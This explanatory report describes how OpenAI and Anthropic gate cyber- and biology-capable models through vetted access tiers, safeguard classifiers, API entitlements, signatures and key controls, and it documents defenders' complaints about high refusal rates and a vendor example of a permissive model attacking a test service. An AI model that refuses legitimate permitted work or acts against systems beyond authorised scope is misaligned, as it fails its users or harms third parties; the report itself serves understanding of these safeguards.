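# Access tiers and signed artefacts for powerful AI models

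## What does it mean to gate a model, and with what tools?

Gating an AI model means giving some people more access to it than others. A developer may reserve a whole model for approved customers, or offer one model to everybody and relax its safeguards for a few. An access tier is the level of permission that determines which models a user can reach and which safeguards apply. Developers who distribute model files can also sign them cryptographically, so that recipients can check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Tiers and signatures serve different purposes, which are easy to confuse.

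The clearest working examples of tiers come from cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the answers that two kinds of account receive to the same request. The request was for working code that exploits a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. Security teams use such code, called a proof of concept, to confirm that a repair holds. An ordinary account got either a notice of possible cybersecurity risk or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. An account in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which admits users after identity checks, got the exploit script, a deliberately vulnerable test server and a written guide to both.

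The underlying model was GPT‑5.5 in both cases, and only the record attached to the account differed. A second request asked for the exploit to be run against a live web address. This time the vetted account was refused too, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a variant that OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and had given to a smaller group, broke into a test service and reported details of its operating system. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate the design but don't show how consistently the system follows it. OpenAI has since renamed its tiers and now lists exploit validation under one called Daybreak Red. Anthropic draws a similar line. The help page for its *Cyber Verification Program* gives exploit validation as an example of work that Claude models may block until the user has joined.

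### Hosted models and downloaded weights

How a developer can gate a model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company working with it. Users send requests over the network, so the provider can check the account behind each request, screen the text and refuse to answer. The alternative is to hand over the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without sending requests to the developer.

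*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a theory of safe deployment on this difference. AI researchers at the time were debating "publication norms", or which models and code to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane argued that researchers were treating a model only as information, when it is also a tool that a developer can let people use without giving away the information. He compared this to giving someone a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Withholding parts of the information does not achieve this, he argued, because the user ends up with either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text with the release alone, but those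 who found a substitute for the missing code online could use the model without restriction.

Structured access, as Shevlane defined it, needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be built into the model or applied through procedures around it. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could strip medicine from the training data, or could vet users and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from removing the use controls, for instance by retraining the model to learn what the developer left out. Hosting the model makes both kinds much easier, since the user holds no copy to modify, and the developer can monitor usage, block people who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. If the software runs on the user's own machine, a licence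 key can restrict who runs it, but Shevlane thought this less secure, and the developer can't directly monitor use.

A year later, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out the options as a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. She treated gating as a further choice available at several of these levels, including the downloadable one, where it means sending weights only to approved applicants. She judged that arrangement unreliable as a technical mechanism because an approved recipient can share a login, a screen, or the files themselves, and the developer cannot fully monitor any of it. She still saw some value in the gate as a barrier to sharing.

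Solaiman's scale gives each system one position at a time, but under the programmes of 2026 a single hosted model has several at once, depending on who is logged in. This is closer to tiered access for different types of actor, a possibility Shevlane mentioned in passing. By June 2026 the leading laboratories were converging on "selective access" for their most cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

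A provider that hosts a model may still not see clearly how it is used. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs, and others reach the model through another company's platform. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company's more permissive models might come with limits in these settings, because OpenAI may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. Anthropic generally requires data retention for its programme but exempts certain organisations. What a provider can do with a hosted model therefore depends on the contract as well as on where the servers are.

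### Four questions and the tools that answer them

A provider that has just received the exploit request and a company about to load a downloaded model face four questions between them, and answering one does not answer the others. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines what that account may do. Checking that a file is the one the developer published is a matter of integrity, or of authenticity when the publisher's identity matters too. Only monitoring addresses what the user is doing with the model.

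The tools for checking files come first because some of the other tools reuse them. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from data of any length. The common hash function SHA‑256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. The string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. Changing one number in a file of many gigabytes has the same effect, so two people can compare hashes to tell whether they hold the same file. A hash alone does not show where the file came from, since an attacker who swaps the file on a website can also swap the hash published beside it.

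A signature closes that gap with a key pair, made up of a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. A toy version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme, illustrates the arithmetic. In this example, the public key is the numbers 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4.

- To sign, the publisher raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. That remainder, 16, is the signature.
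- To check, the recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash of the file, so the signature is good.

If someone has altered the file so that its hash is now 5, the recipient's calculation still gives 4, and the mismatch exposes the change. To forge a signature for the altered file, the attacker would need the private key. In the toy example, anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use them to work out the private key, 7. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no known method can factor in practical time on today's computers. Signing formats specify how publishers apply this to a model made of many files, and those formats have their own problems.

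Key pairs can also authenticate users. OpenAI requires people who apply as individuals to own a physical security key, a small device that holds a private key. At login the website sends a random number, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature using the public key it has on record. A stolen password alone is therefore not enough to log in. But the check establishes only that someone has the device. Vetting links the device to a named person, and that person to a legitimate job, through checks on identity, organisation, work and security before access is granted.

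Authorisation relies on entitlements, which record the outcome of vetting in a form software can read. An entitlement is a permission attached to an account, project, role or program, and software checks it before allowing an action. For example, a request to OpenAI's API can set the field `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_red`, but this takes effect only if the organisation holds the matching approval and has enabled it for that project. An engineer at an approved company can therefore log in and still get standard refusals because the administrator never enabled the approval for the project.

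Monitoring relies heavily on safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or outputs and block or flag those they rate as dangerous. For illustration, a classifier might give "write a program that steals saved passwords" a danger score of 0.97 and "how do password managers store passwords?" a score of 0.10, and block everything above 0.80. The classifier works alongside the main model's trained refusals, and an access tier can loosen either layer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a tier that removes the system-level screening of cybersecurity requests for approved defenders. The underlying model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, still declined some of their requests, such as help with penetration tests (authorised break-ins) on systems in live use. OpenAI responded by training another model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, to refuse less. The usual phrase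 for such a setting, "reduced refusals", can therefore refer to tiers that differ considerably in what they allow.

Attestation extends integrity checks from files to running machines. An attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, about what that hardware is or what software it is running. Suppose a developer wants to confirm that a server is running approved software before sending it the key to an encrypted model. The developer sends the server a random number. A chip in the server signs that number together with a hash of the software it has loaded, using a private key protected inside the hardware. The developer sends the model's key only if the signature is valid and the hash matches the approved one. The random number prevents the server from reusing a statement signed before someone changed the software.

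### Why one rule for everyone was costly

Without tiers, a developer would apply the same safeguards to every user, which works tolerably well for plainly malicious requests but badly for dual-use requests, where the same help serves good and bad ends. Dual-use requests are common in security work because defenders routinely carry out the attacker's steps. A penetration tester tries to break in, and an analyst has to attempt the exploit to know whether a repair holds. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gave the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone about to patch the code or attack it.

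A better classifier does not remove this difficulty if it reads only the request. Identical text gets the same score whoever typed it, so no threshold can let the defender through and stop the attacker. In an invented example, 1,000 people send the exploit request, 990 of them defenders and 10 attackers. Under one rule for all, the developer either refuses the 990 or serves the 10. If vetting instead admits 600 of the defenders and, by mistake, one attacker, a rule that answers only admitted users serves 601 people and refuses 399, of whom 390 had honest reasons. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage the one attacker can do with the answer, and on whether the nine others can get the same help from another model.

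Developers have acknowledged the drawbacks of applying a single rule to all users of their own products. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work, and the company is still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests caught by mistake. Writing about its plans for Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos models to a limited group of organisations securing critical software, Anthropic called making safeguards both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". OpenAI concluded in April 2026 that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

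Developers can also restrict the kinds of output users can get. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the riskiest behaviour arises when a user can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower when the user can receive only a fixed kind of result, such as a patch. In Anthropic's Claude Security product, customers choose code to scan and receive findings and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This approach depends less on judging each user, though a finding about a flaw in widely shared open-source code would also be useful to an attacker. It also doesn't help penetration testers, who need exploits to do their job.

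The developer has to trust that tester, because tiers control who can use a model and signatures identify files, but neither shows what a user intends to do. In OpenAI's second example, the user supplied a web address and asked the model to attack it. The user's tier was evidence that someone had vetted the team. Had the model been a signed download, the signature would have been evidence that the weights were genuine. Neither would show whether the team had permission to test the machine at that address. Monitoring would have recorded the address and the attack, but someone would still have had to find out who owned the machine and what they had agreed to. OpenAI makes users responsible for testing only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

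## Who is admitted to which tier, and on what evidence?

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI took applications, with proof of identity as the first requirement. Anthropic instead gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations, chosen for how much damage attackers could do by breaking their software. By December both companies ran application schemes. Their tiers look similar on paper, but the companies still ask for different evidence.

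### From chosen partners to applications

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals on security work, and a limited set of organisations received more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added tiers for users willing to also authenticate themselves as cybersecurity defenders. The highest tiers gave access to GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code, as analysts usually have to do with malware. OpenAI wanted thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in the overall programme, but at first it gave GPT‑5.4‑Cyber only to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. It also gave the model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate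 its capabilities and safeguards.

OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria for access, such as identity verification, that it could automate over time, because it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Automating checks is easier for identity than for purpose. When OpenAI released GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in May, it offered the preview to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, and an identity check can't establish that someone has that job.

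Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in early April by giving roughly 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and added about 150 more on 2 June. The first group included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), which also relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. The June group came from more than 15 countries and included organizations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. After being chosen, partners also had to meet security requirements.

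It would be hard to extend this way of picking partners from 200 to the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected to need such capabilities in time. For them, Anthropic had the original Cyber Verification Program, which took applications and offered a single level of reduced safeguards on the less cyber-capable Opus and Sonnet models. According to Cycode, a security vendor that joined, membership unlocked dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but activities with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone.

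The general public got a third arrangement in June with the release of Fable 5, a Mythos-class model. Axios reported that it passed some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8. Later that month, a US export control directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations after government approval on 26 June, while other Glasswing partners were still waiting.

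The present tiers date from the second half of the year. In August OpenAI split its programme, by then part of a wider effort called Daybreak, into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Defenders had been complaining, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers.

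In the merger, Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, and according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) they needed no new approval for the models they already used. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids and that Red Team Access does not cover their work. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough. Some organisations may therefore hold Anthropic's widest permissions because their software was important in the spring, although that is no longer a basis for admission.

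### The tiers at the end of 2026

The table gives Anthropic's tiers as of early December and OpenAI's as of late November. A red team attacks its own organisation's or a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. "Mainline" is OpenAI's word for its general-purpose models, as opposed to the variants it trains for security work.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Models | What stays blocked |
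|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, vulnerability triage and validation | Organisations and individuals | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Work that needs a higher tier, such as penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | The above, plus authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit and offensive tool development | Organisations only | The same | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
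| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | The same | Activities that Anthropic bans in every tier |
| OpenAI, standard use | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching, general defence | No application | Mainline models, including Astra | Whatever the standard safeguards catch; no cyber models |
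| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response, patch validation | Individuals and organisations | Reduced refusals on GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna | Standard safeguards on Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models; no cyber models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses and other enterprises | GPT‑5.6 Cyber, plus reduced refusals on mainline models, including Astra | GPT‑6 Cyber; whatever the remaining safeguards catch |
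| OpenAI, Daybreak Red with GPT‑6 Cyber approval | The same | Daybreak Red organisations, by separate approval | GPT‑6 Cyber as well | Whatever the remaining safeguards catch |

In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything requested with stated malicious intent. In May, OpenAI said that even for vetted users of GPT‑5.5 it would continue to block credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping access to a machine after breaking in), malware deployment and exploitation of other people's systems, but its current rules depend mainly on whether the user has authority to test the system. Both companies warn that approved users will still have some requests refused even when their tier allows the work.

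Anthropic's tiers all include the same models and differ only in their safeguards, while OpenAI's tiers differ in both. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier get reduced refusals on GPT‑6 Sol but not on the newer GPT‑6.1 Sol or GPT‑6.2 Sol, so they have to choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one with standard refusals. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

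Access to a restricted model may also give users only the public model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, which members of the Cyber Verification Program can use today, and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. In April, by contrast, Glasswing partners could use a model that was not available to the public in any form.

The highest tiers an individual can apply for are Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. A few individuals hold Daybreak Red as an exception, but only organisations can apply for it. An independent penetration tester therefore cannot apply for the tier that covers their work, whatever evidence they have, because that tier is open only to organisations.

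### What applicants have to show

At the lowest tier, most of the evidence concerns identity. An individual applying for Defense Access shows Anthropic a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its account administrators must apply. Both then describe their security work. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that researchers with a record of disclosing vulnerabilities could apply. Anthropic's checklist sets no minimum record, though it advises applicants to make their bug bounty (rewards for reporting flaws) profiles public. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18 and to verify their identity.

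An identity check lets the company attach a name to the account, which makes a ban harder to evade and probably deters some people who would misuse an anonymous account.

Anthropic requires applicants for Red Team Access to provide evidence of the work itself, which varies by type of applicant. An in-house red team needs proof of a wider security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name its team and leader, give its approximate size, confirm that every test is authorised in advance, and show competence through a certified tester, public work or a redacted test report. Government red teams face similar requirements but don't need proof of a security programme. An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least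 a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers and a document from a job in the past 12 months.

| Evidence | What it shows | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Government photo ID and live selfie | The applicant is the person on the document | The issuing state, through the identity check |
| Business registration | The organisation exists in law | A public registry |
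| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report | Outsiders have examined how the organisation manages security | An auditor |
| Offensive security certification, such as OSCP or GPEN | A tester has passed an exam in attack techniques | The certifying body |
| Recent CVE credit | The firm has found or reported a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities | The published record |
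| CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO accreditation | The firm has met a recognised standard for security testers or assessors | The accrediting body |
| Redacted test report or statement of work | The applicant has probably done this kind of work before | Mostly the applicant |
| Confirmation that tests have advance authorisation | The applicant promises to get permission | The applicant alone |
| Security controls, such as background checks and strong login protection | The applicant claims to have them | The applicant alone, when applying |
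| Description of the intended work | What the applicant plans to do, or wants Anthropic to believe | The applicant alone |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without the applicant's help. It asks for links to a registry, a certification directory or an issuer's page, and warns that it usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These rules make crude forgery harder, but they work only for facts that somebody else has already recorded.

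Several of those facts are better evidence of skill than of intent. An offensive security certificate makes it less likely that the applicant is an amateur looking for trouble, but a malicious applicant who holds one could do more with the model. A CVE credit is somewhat better evidence of conduct, because the holder found a flaw that became public. But one recent credit can meet the evidence requirement for a testing firm, and credits may be getting easier to earn. In September Anthropic began letting the public use Fable 5.1 to discover vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them, so an applicant could use one model to build the record needed to qualify for access to another.

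A penetration test is a crime without the system owner's permission. That permission is the most important fact to establish, but the evidence for it is the weakest, because Anthropic accepts the applicant's word. An in-house team confirms in advance that someone with authority approves each test, and a small firm might supply a client reference for a past job. Neither document shows that the owner of the next target has given permission. Relying on promises is understandable, because collecting signed permission for every test would be slow and would expose clients' names.

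Anthropic warns that meeting the requirements for a given type of applicant doesn't guarantee approval, and it keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access. In October it listed reasons it might turn an organisation down, including the legal environment the organisation operates in, the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Anthropic had removed the list from its help page by early December, which leaves rejected applicants with less information about why they might have been turned down.

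OpenAI publishes less about what an organisation must prove. It may ask about the applicant's security capabilities, planned workflows and account, and it weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion is a judgement about how useful the applicant is, so it fits poorly with the objective criteria that OpenAI promised in April. It also seems likely to favour large vendors over a hospital that only wants to protect itself. No contract or purchase guarantees access.

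Anthropic's review times now differ by tier. In October, it aimed to respond to every applicant within seven business days. It now aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but warns that high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. Specialized Access has no target, because Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth together with the US government. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a higher one. OpenAI gives no target on its help page. A two-day target probably gives reviewers time to match names against registries, but little time to find out what a company does.

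### What stricter vetting costs

Vetting can admit malicious applicants or reject legitimate ones, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 people apply for a tier and 20 of them are malicious. Vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the legitimate ones.

- Of the 20 malicious applicants, it rejects 18 and admits 2.
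- Of the 9,980 legitimate applicants, it rejects 499 and admits 9,481.

Of the 517 people the provider has turned away, 499 (about 97%) had honest reasons to apply. The check is good, since a malicious applicant is 18 times as likely to fail it as a legitimate one, but nearly all applicants are honest, so most of the people it rejects are too. A rejection is therefore poor evidence against anybody, and if a provider shared its rejections with other companies as a list of suspects, most of the people on it would be defenders.

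Suppose the provider asks for one more certificate, so that vetting rejects 95% of malicious applicants and 10% of legitimate ones. It then admits 1 attacker instead of 2, but turns away 998 defenders instead of 499. That tradeoff looks poor for help with malware analysis, since most of the benefit goes to defenders and an attacker gains relatively little. For attacks on a power grid, one wrong admission could easily do more harm than 499 wrong refusals. The best argument for having several tiers is that the provider can run a quick check where mistakes do little harm and reserve the slow one for where they could do a lot.

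The result also depends on how many attackers apply. With 200 malicious applicants among the 10,000, the original check would admit 20 of them, and the share of rejected applicants who are honest would fall to about 73%. Attackers have more reason to apply for a more powerful tier, so a provider can't assume that the proportion of attackers among applicants will be the same for the highest tier as for the lowest.

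Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which further complicates the calculation. If everyone rejected in the original example reapplied, and the second review made mistakes at the same rates independently of the first, about 474 of the 499 legitimate applicants and 2 of the 18 malicious ones would get in, doubling the number of attackers admitted. Real reviews are not independent, because an honest firm can come back with a stronger document, as Anthropic encourages, and an attacker can learn what exposed the first application.

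A rejection rate of 5% also doesn't show who is wrongly refused. Mistakes are likely to affect people whose work leaves few public records, such as new firms and testers who cannot show clients' reports. The rate also omits people excluded by rule. A freelance tester who sees that Red Team Access is only open to organisations won't apply, so nobody will count that as a wrong refusal. The number of wrong refusals would also grow if the programmes reached the scale that Anthropic expects. Among 200,000 legitimate applicants, a 5% error rate means 10,000 wrong refusals.

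### Biology

Approval for cybersecurity does not carry over to other dangerous subjects. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program leaves the safeguards on biology in place at every tier, so a company that does both kinds of research needs a separate approval for each.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its mainline models for work such as vaccine development, genomics and public health. There is a separate route to GPT‑Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model. Applicants for the mainline models must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Reviewers can check that purpose against public information. It is easier to see why a cancer institute would want help with tumour genetics than why a logistics company would want help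 with viruses.

Much of the rest depends on warranties in a contract. On the form, the customer affirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against abuse of access by insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It also promises to report suspected unauthorised access or misuse within 24 hours. A false statement is a material breach, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that violates the terms. These penalties give a university or drug company strong reasons to answer truthfully. A shell company with no assets would have much less to fear from them, so the checks on identity and affiliation must keep such applicants out.

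OpenAI has also described a narrower scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for select institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI offers them a less restricted version of its services after a review that considers biosafety and security controls. It calls its approach to dual-use biology conservative and concedes that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

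Anthropic opened its strongest models to biologists later than to security teams. In August, four months after the first Glasswing partners received Mythos, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models, and its Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. The company had just enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme for Mythos, which it was building with the US government. By mid-November, researchers could apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

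## How does an approval become a permission that software enforces?

When OpenAI approves a company for Daybreak Red, nothing changes at first for the company's engineers. Every Daybreak control is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, and requests keep getting standard refusals until an administrator changes the settings. The approval applies to an organisation, so OpenAI's servers must check whether it covers each request, using the request's key, project, model and network address.

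### One request from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants to use GPT‑6 Cyber to test an exploit against a copy of its own payment server. The bank has submitted OpenAI's intake form and passed a "Know Your Business" check through Persona, an identity verification company. OpenAI has approved the bank for Daybreak Red and, separately, for GPT‑6 Cyber.

A program at the bank now sends a request to OpenAI's Responses API. The request includes an API key, a secret string that belongs to one project in the bank's account. It also specifies a model, `gpt-6-cyber`, and a tier, by setting the field `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_red`. The model answers with reduced refusals only if the request meets every condition in this table, though the servers may check them in a different order.

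| What has to be true | Who controls it | A request that would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The key belongs to the project that has Daybreak on | The bank | One with a key from an old project |
| The organisation has approval for Red | OpenAI | One from an organisation with approval for Blue only |
| Red is on for the project, which can't be the default one | An owner of the bank's API organisation | One from a new project that nobody has set up |
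| The organisation has approval for this model | OpenAI | One from a Red organisation that has only GPT‑5.6 Cyber |
| The request comes from a network address on the bank's list | The bank | One from an engineer's home connection |
| If the project has zero data retention, it also has Private Safety Processing | OpenAI and the bank | One from a ZDR project without it |
| The request asks for Red | Whoever wrote the program | One with the field set to `standard` |

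The address list is a default requirement for GPT‑6 Cyber, while Private Safety Processing is a general requirement for projects with ZDR. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. Until then, safety systems compatible with ZDR judged each exchange separately, so they could miss a danger that appears only across several exchanges. The new system is meant to detect such dangers without OpenAI keeping prompts or answers.

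Either the bank or OpenAI can block the request. The bank can leave Daybreak off, and its administrators can't turn on more than OpenAI has approved. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, the switch for Red doesn't appear in the settings of an organisation that is eligible only for Blue.

Anyone can type `daybreak_red` in the tier field, so naming a tier doesn't grant permission to use it. The servers use the field only to choose among permissions that the project already has. Similarly, typing `sudo` on a Linux or Mac computer asks the system to run one command with administrator rights, but the system first checks whether the user is on a list of people allowed those rights.

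The field doesn't change the model either. OpenAI warns that requesting `daybreak_red` won't switch the user to GPT‑6 Cyber or grant access to it, and that the customer must name the model separately. Some combinations have no effect. For example, a request that pairs `daybreak_blue` with GPT‑6.2 Sol still gets standard safeguards. For GPT‑6 Sol, customers should ask for Blue even if they hold Red.

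OpenAI suggests testing the setup by asking the model for a proof of concept for the React flaw it used to demonstrate its tiers in the spring. A successful answer is reasonably good evidence that the permission is on. A refusal is harder to interpret, because it may come from a wrong key, a missing approval or a safeguard that still applies to approved users. The administrator then has to check the settings one at a time.

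### Why the permission starts off and stays narrow

The design follows the computer security principle of least privilege. Each person or program should have only the permissions its task requires, so that a mistake or a stolen password does as little damage as possible. OpenAI similarly advises customers to keep ordinary account permissions to the narrowest scope required.

Daybreak can apply the principle to a single request. The bank could run its exploit tests under Red and then have a general-purpose model with standard safeguards summarise the results. If an attacker had hidden a malicious instruction in those results, the model reading it would still have its normal refusals. Control is less precise in OpenAI's Agents API, where a model works through a task over many steps, because the customer chooses the tier for a whole session. The Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, has a switch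 for Daybreak that is off by default.

In an earlier version of its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI had customers pick a tier by model name. For example, `gpt-daybreak-red` stood for GPT‑5.6 Cyber. Customers also had to create or refresh a project's key after changing the project's settings. Amazon's Bedrock service still puts the tier in the model's name for Daybreak Blue. Putting the tier in a separate field instead lets one model run with different safeguards from one request to the next.

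The default has changed too. With older models, a request that left out the field got the highest Daybreak tier available to it. Starting with GPT‑6.1 Terra, it gets standard safeguards. The newer rule seems clearly better, because people notice an unexpected refusal but may never notice that a program is running with permissions it doesn't need.

Neither company lets customers attach these permissions to the default project or workspace. Work tends to end up in a default project when nobody has chosen another place for it, so the project may well contain a customer chatbot or a forgotten experiment. OpenAI forbids Daybreak in customer-facing products, and a separate project for internal security work makes that rule easier to follow. Only an owner of the whole API organisation, not the project's owner, can turn Daybreak on for a project, so a team that wants reduced refusals has to persuade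 somebody with wider responsibility.

People who use ChatGPT or Codex get their permissions through workspace roles, which administrators set up separately from API projects. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, a member keeps access to a feature if any of their roles grants it, even if that role only inherits the workspace's default setting. An administrator who left Daybreak on by default and turned it off in one role might therefore not remove anyone's access. OpenAI tells administrators to turn it off for the workspace first and then turn it on for the roles that need it.

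Anthropic attaches permissions to workspaces in its Console, where developers manage API access, and to custom roles on Enterprise plans. On Team plans the permission covers every user and the customer can't narrow it, which may be why those plans qualify only for Defense Access. Companies that hold several tiers should keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. If everyone shared one workspace with the widest tier, any member's stolen login would carry the widest permissions, though the setup would be simpler. Anthropic suggests Defense Access for most of the security team and for developers who do some security work, and Specialized Access only for the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks.

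### Seat limits

Anthropic also limits how many people can use its upper tiers. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, while Defense Access has no default limit. A customer can fill empty seats without applying again, but only with members of the team it named in its application.

Every administrator of the Console organisation takes up a seat, presumably because administrators can add themselves to a workspace. If the total goes over the limit, every workspace loses access until the customer fixes it. Suppose the bank has 21 testers and 4 administrators, which fills the 25 seats of Specialized Access. If it appoints one more administrator to handle billing, all 21 testers lose access.

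By suspending everyone instead of locking out only the 26th person, Anthropic forces the customer to review its list. A customer with 25 people still working would have little reason to do that, and the most recent arrival isn't necessarily the one who shouldn't be there. But a clerical mistake can then stop authorised work, perhaps while the customer is under attack. The rule also limits only the number of people, not how much they do, and one tester can run many automated sessions.

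None of these controls determines which machines the model can reach. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* leaves that to the customer, and recommends that a program compare each action the model proposes with the approved scope, block anything unauthorised, and stop if no review is available. The bank would be wise to run GPT‑6 Cyber on a network where it can reach only the test server.

### From copied keys to hardware

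Enforcement depends on the credential sent with each request. Anyone who has an API key can use it. The server checks that the key is valid, but a copy passes the same check. Someone who finds the bank's key in a log file or shared code can send requests as the bank, with whatever access tier the bank has enabled for that project.

An address list makes the copied key less useful. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, the API rejects requests from other addresses with the error `ip_not_authorized`, even when the key is valid. The list doesn't help if the attacker has broken into a machine on the bank's network, since requests from there come from an approved address. Administrators may also overlook that a project's own list replaces the organisation's list, so a permissive project list overrides a strict one set for the whole organisation.

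Expiry dates limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Anthropic currently requires API keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average, whereas a permanent key works until somebody notices the theft and cancels it. But a few days is plenty of time to ask for an exploit, and an attacker who can still read the bank's key storage can take the next key too.

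The next step is to stop storing keys. In workload identity federation, a program proves its identity through a system that already knows it, such as the cloud service where it runs. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the exchange, which for a nightly code scan on GitHub would go like this:

1. GitHub gives the scan a signed statement, valid for a short time, about which job it is and which code repository it belongs to.
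2. The scan sends this statement to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with rules that the bank's administrator has written, such as "accept only jobs from the payments repository".
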